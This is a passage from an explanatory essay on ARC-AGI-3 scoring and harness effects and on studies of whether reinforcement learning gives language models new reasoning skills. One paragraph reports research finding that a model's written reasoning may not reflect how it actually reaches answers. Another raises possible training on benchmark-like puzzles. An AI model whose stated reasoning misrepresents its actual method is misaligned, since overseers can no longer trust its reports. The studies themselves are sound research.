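If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 10 gets 100%, one that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 50 gets 4%. The limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut from outweighing everything else. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the last counts for a third of the score and the first for a fifteenth. No game can contribute more than the weight of the levels completed, so finishing early levels quickly can't make up for leaving later ones unfinished.

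The best model at the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system that completed only the first level of four of the 55 games, as efficiently as people do, would get about that score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by 24 July, according to the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one testing program and 99.9% with another.

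### What the model keeps between moves

Such a testing program, or harness, passes each picture of the game to the model and each of the model's actions back to the game. It also determines what information the model keeps from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and software condenses the history when it gets too long.

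With the Standard harness, the model is like a player who forgets every thought after each move and has to rely on a notebook. If it worked out a rule but didn't write it down, it must work it out again. The results at different settings for how much the model reasons suggest that this explains most of the difference:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
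| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap is 80 points at low effort and 36 at maximum effort. Astra hardly needed to think longer at each move when it had its earlier reasoning, and longer thinking made up for only part of the loss when it didn't. The table doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the retained reasoning and how much from the condensed history, because the adapter provides both.

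Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that the official test understated the ability of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed history.

The foundation had good reasons for its original rule against harnesses in official scores. Before the release, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with such a harness on a variant of one game, but 0.0% both ways on another game. The harness's builders had evidently supplied much of the solution to the first game, so a high score with it reflects their ingenuity as well as the model's.

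The same objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter. Retained reasoning contains no hints about puzzles, and a model can use it in any long task. The people in the human tests had no notebooks, but they remembered what they had just been thinking. The higher score is therefore evidence about whether one trained system can handle unfamiliar games. It applies to the model together with its memory, just as the universality of the Gemini system depended on a text stored outside the model.

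The Standard result is better for comparing companies' models, since they all play under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should manage with notes alone. ARC Prize now reports both figures. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that rival developers have no access to the adapter, but ARC Prize's open-source testing code documents both harnesses.

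### How Astra played

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even successful machines to need many more actions than people. Systems that try everything do, but leading models tend either to miss a game's rules or to work them out and then play about as efficiently as a person.

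Under the Standard harness, Astra kept notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In one note, it recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together.

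A run can be efficient in actions and still be expensive. The run at maximum effort with the adapter cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. Human participants received about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. The score excludes this difference by design because it measures how much experience of a game a player needs, not how much computation.

### What a nearly perfect score means

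At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people might later say artificial general intelligence was created around this time. He added, according to Live Science, "I think it might be about this model." ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that it is a general intelligence. The foundation had said at the outset that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

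ARC Prize's interpretation fits the evidence better. The games are small, each action always has the same effect in the same situation, and every level has a fixed way to win. An agent that fails can normally start again, so the games contain nothing like the two doors, where one wrong choice is final. But the player does have to explore and, unlike AdA, infer the goal. Astra's result therefore shows that a trained system can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game from a little experience, contrary to an old objection. It doesn't show how such systems would do when feedback is slow, goals are vague or mistakes have lasting effects.

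It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. The foundation suspects that developers trained earlier models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its first two benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. Although the model had never seen the hidden puzzles, it had probably seen many similar ones.

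The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent this by making the hidden games differ from the public ones, but a developer could still generate thousands of small puzzle games with unexplained rules and train a model on them. The foundation says that its official scores should discount such preparation as far as possible. There is no public evidence that OpenAI prepared Astra in this way. If it did, the 99.9% would resemble AdA's success on new XLand tasks, which came after the agent had practised learning such games. Otherwise, the score would show transfer to games much less like anything in Astra's training data. An outsider would need to know what was in that data to tell which is true.

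## What reinforcement learning teaches language models

A language model learns from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning. If it solves more problems afterwards, reinforcement learning may have taught it new skills, or may have made it more reliable at using skills it already had. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mainly over mathematics and programming. If the sceptics are right that the model only becomes more reliable, then what it learned from text limits the solutions reinforcement learning can find.

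### Training on checked answers

In this kind of training, the model gets a problem, such as an equation with a known solution or a programming task with a set of tests. It writes out its reasoning and an answer. A program then checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Unlike Malach's training data, the problems do not have to come with the intermediate steps.

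A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. An attempt with reward r gets the score

A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training then makes the tokens of attempts with positive scores more likely and those of attempts with negative scores less likely. If one of eight attempts is right, the average reward is 0.125, so the right attempt scores about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is why the method struggles with the hardest problems, which are the ones that would require new skills.

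### Rare skills and absent skills

The usual way to look for new skills is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

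A model that solves a problem 2% of the time looks unable to solve it in an ordinary test, but given 256 attempts it almost always succeeds at least once. Reinforcement learning can easily strengthen this skill, because if the model makes attempts in groups of eight, about one group in seven contains a right answer. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group in 1,250 does. At a rate of zero, the model never earns a reward however long it practises, so it has to acquire the skill some other way.

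No finite test can distinguish the last two rows of the table with certainty. Even after 1,000 failures in a row, a success rate of up to about 0.3% is plausible. Strictly speaking, hardly any skill is absent, because a language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random typing would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the model can find a solution in a practical number of attempts.

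### The case that training only makes models more reliable

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. For mathematics they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and several versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after, given 128 attempts at each.

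They also followed the smallest Qwen2.5 model through training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the model's single-attempt success rate on both the training problems and new ones. The next 300 steps added 16 percentage points on the training problems but only three on new ones, and the share of new problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by more than four points. Much of the later improvement was therefore specific to the training problems.

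The base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the trained model solved 19 with many attempts, and the base model solved those 19 and four others. In one set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six, and the trained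 model for four of six. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, gave similar results.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what the model could solve. A version of Qwen2.5 distilled from DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model however many attempts they were given. This fits the arithmetic of the table, because a teacher's solution gives the model something to learn from even if its own success rate is zero.

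Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the reasoning of trained models was already present in the base models, but their evidence for this is weaker. They measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model, which is low when the base model gives the tokens high probability on average. The perplexity was low, but the solutions came from only two problems, and the average can hide a few unlikely but decisive tokens. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives five of them a probability of one in a thousand each. These five raise the perplexity by about 3.5%, yet make the whole solution 10^15 times less likely.

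The loss of breadth also depends on how the model is trained. Yue and colleagues trained the model briefly with each of six algorithms. With three of them, it solved slightly more of the new problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. These differences were under one point, so they show neither a loss nor a real gain.

### Longer training and new combinations

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 study called ProRL. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider variety of tasks, with measures to stop it from settling too early on a few kinds of answer. They reported that the trained model did better than the starting model even when both had many attempts, including on some tasks where the starting model had failed every time. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training could have this effect. ProRL is good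 evidence that short training runs don't show the limits of reinforcement learning, but a starting model that fails every time may still have a very small chance of success.

The DELTA study, by Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025), looked for skills that the base model lacked as completely as possible. It used artificial families of programming problems, some of which the base model never solved in a large number of attempts. Because rewarding only complete solutions would have given the model nothing to learn from, the study began with partial credit for programs that passed some of the tests. Rewards stayed near zero for a long time, then the model's success rate rose abruptly until it solved almost every problem in the family. The new skill carried over to similar problems and to some new combinations, but much less to problems that needed a different kind of strategy.

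This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model an algorithm it almost never produces on its own. But the training, like AlphaEvolve, depends on people finding a way to score partial progress.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn to combine skills. They invented functions that change strings of letters, so the model couldn't have seen combinations of them in its training text. They first taught the model to apply each function separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that required two functions in a row then taught it to combine them, even in longer chains than any it had practised. Imitating correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

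Their result suggests that the two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. Suppose a problem has six steps and the model gets each step right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem in about one attempt in 15,600, so the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is 1.6%. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the six-step problem more than half the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now often solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

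### Replications in 2026

Two studies from 2026 repeated the comparison with other models. Cai and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and tested them on two years of AIME problems and on the easier MATH-500. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but the results varied widely. Qwen3-8B rose from 12% to 37% on AIME 2025, while Llama 3.1 fell from 74% to 55% on MATH-500.

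They then tried a remedy for the problems on which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they identified problems the model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts. They picked twenty of these, had a stronger model write solutions, and trained the weaker model on them before continuing with reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. This gain comes from the stronger model's solutions and reinforcement learning together, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

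The five base models had left 538 problems unsolved between them. After the combined training, they solved 226 of these, but 350 problems were now unsolved, so the models must have failed on 38 that they could solve before. Some of these changes are due to luck, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will often fail in one set of 256 attempts and succeed in the next.

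The study's starting scores are also oddly low. Neither Qwen3-8B nor a model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning solved any of the 2024 AIME problems with a single attempt at each. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 20% on the same problems for the base version of Qwen3-8B. Something in the test may have lowered the models' scores, in which case part of the improvement could be ability they already had.

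Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at what training changes, using 120 AIME problems and a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights. They built a hybrid that runs the base model and the trained model side by side and compares their most likely tokens at each position. If the two tokens match, the hybrid samples from the base model as usual. If they differ, it uses the trained model's token.

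| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

Training nearly doubled the base model's success rate with one attempt but made no difference with 256 attempts, which confirms Yue and colleagues' main finding.

The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, yet in the main experiment it achieved about 90% of the improvement with one attempt. Some of these tokens are trivial. The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and forcing the untrained base model to do the same raised its success rate from 10.0% to 13.2%. Other tokens depend on the context. The trained model writes "Wait" about six times per solution, often before checking its work, while the base model hardly ever does. The trained model had learned where "Wait"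 helps. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the word by a fixed rule instead, the success rate fell to 4.5%.

The last row of the table also shows a weakness in the usual argument from pass@k. A trained model that solves no more problems in 256 attempts than its base model may have learned nothing new, or it may have gained some solutions and lost others. The trained model's answers had become much more alike. Sixteen of its solutions to the same problem had about three different openings, compared with nearly sixteen for the base model. The hybrid kept more of the base model's variety and solved six points more than the trained model. Its lead over the base model was about as large, but could be due to chance. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own result with 256 attempts suggests, though Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove it had found reasoning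 unavailable to the base model.

The checker looks only at the answer, so a rising success rate is also weak evidence that the written reasoning has improved. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes two tests of this reasoning. One cuts the reasoning short at different points to see whether the model's answer changes, and the other checks whether a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning. The paper concludes that rewarding right answers is not enough to make a model's reasoning pass these tests. A model that has improved at a task may therefore not be following the method it writes down.

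### Training on one kind of puzzle and testing on another

Whether a skill is new to the model is a separate question from how widely the model can use it. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, built 179 puzzles and games that a model sees as pictures. They trained a model on one category of puzzles at a time, keeping two puzzles from each category for testing. The table gives the change in score, in points out of 100, compared with the untrained model:

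| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

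Training on one category usually helps with others. Training on geometry helped least and made the model worse at three other categories. Meng and colleagues suggest that the geometry tasks are too narrow. Many require only a single quantity, such as an area, which the model can learn to read off the picture, whereas an algorithmic task requires working through several steps. Cognition covers more varied skills, such as rotating objects mentally and completing patterns, and they rank it as the most broadly useful category.

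That ranking is fragile because it includes the gain on the category used for training. Without it, training on Cognition raises scores by a total of 16.4 points and training on Algorithmic by 27.8. But this comparison is unfair to Cognition, because every kind of training raised scores on the Cognition tests, and the comparison counts Algorithmic's gain on them but not Cognition's. On the four categories that neither was trained on, Cognition leads by 14.2 points to 12.3. Geometry comes last however the gains are counted. Breadth is a plausible explanation, but the categories also differ in size and difficulty, and the experiment did not vary breadth alone.

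Surprisingly, training on Puzzles or Algorithmic tasks raised scores in the Logic column slightly more than training on Logic did. The model may have learned useful habits from any of these categories that are not logical skills, such as reading a grid carefully or giving its answer in the right form.

The results are weaker for games that take many moves. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. In 2048, sliding the board merges equal tiles, and in Sokoban, the player pushes boxes to marked squares without getting them stuck. These are the scores after training on one game:

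| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Training on any of the games improved the model at FrozenLake. At the other games, it improved much more by practising the game itself than by practising a different one. Training on FrozenLake made it almost perfect at that game but worse at 2048. Meng and colleagues think it had learned to make cautious local moves, which work poorly in 2048, where each move shifts the whole board.

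Help from people also made a large difference. The model learned better when each picture came with a written description. In Sokoban, it learned well with the rules in its instructions but hardly at all without them. But in Minesweeper it did better without the rules, perhaps because the numbers on the board already give a lot of feedback.

### An agent that writes its own rulebook

Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, built an agent that has to discover a game's rules itself. At the start it is told only which actions are available, and it gets a reward only if it wins. The agent uses a small language model, Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, in several roles. Before each move, the model predicts in words what every possible action would lead to. Later it uses the games it has played to rewrite two documents, a rulebook and a playbook of advice. Reinforcement learning also adjusts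 the model's weights.

On a five-by-five Minesweeper board with three mines, the agent learned to win about 54% of its games. The untrained model won 26% even when it had the correct rules. The agent reached 97% on FrozenLake and 84% on a Sokoban puzzle with a single box. Its scores were only three or four points lower on layouts it had not practised. Revising the rulebook was essential in Minesweeper, where an agent that wrote its rules once and never changed them improved at first, then got worse.

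A version that chose its moves without writing any reasoning could not learn. Its attempts at a given layout either all succeeded or all failed, even in groups of 64, so GRPO had no differences in outcome to learn from. Written reasoning therefore helped by varying the attempts enough for some to succeed where others failed, which has little to do with the quality of the reasoning.

To test transfer, Wang and colleagues fixed the weights of an agent trained on FrozenLake and let it play Minesweeper. It won 46.9% of the games, not far below the 53.5% won by the agent trained on Minesweeper. An agent trained on Minesweeper also improved as it played FrozenLake. The agents learned the new game in context by revising the rulebook and playbook every five games. AdA also learned in context in XLand, but it used a memory of earlier attempts instead of written notes.

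Wang and colleagues conclude that training on one game taught the agent how to reason and plan in another. That may be true, but they compared the agent with an untrained model that had the correct rules and no playbook of its own. Part of the difference between 26% and 46.9% could therefore come from the playbook, which might help an untrained model just as much. Letting the untrained model write and revise its own playbook would show how much the training on FrozenLake contributed.

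### From games to mathematics

In SPIRAL (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues reported transfer between less similar tasks. They trained a language model by self-play on simple games such as Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The model then scored higher on mathematics tests, although its reinforcement learning had included no mathematics problems. The researchers found some of the same habits in its play and its mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and weighing outcomes by their probability. Self-play has the advantage of needing no collection of problems with known answers.

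Poker and mathematics share these habits, so the explanation is reasonable. But a higher mathematics score can have simpler causes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, forcing the model to start with a single set word produced about a third of the improvement that reinforcement learning on mathematics did. In another study from 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards in training were random. A model could therefore gain from card games because it learned to reason about cases, or because almost any kind of training would have brought out mathematical ability it already had. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare game training with equally long training on meaningless rewards, and to repeat the comparison with models from several developers.
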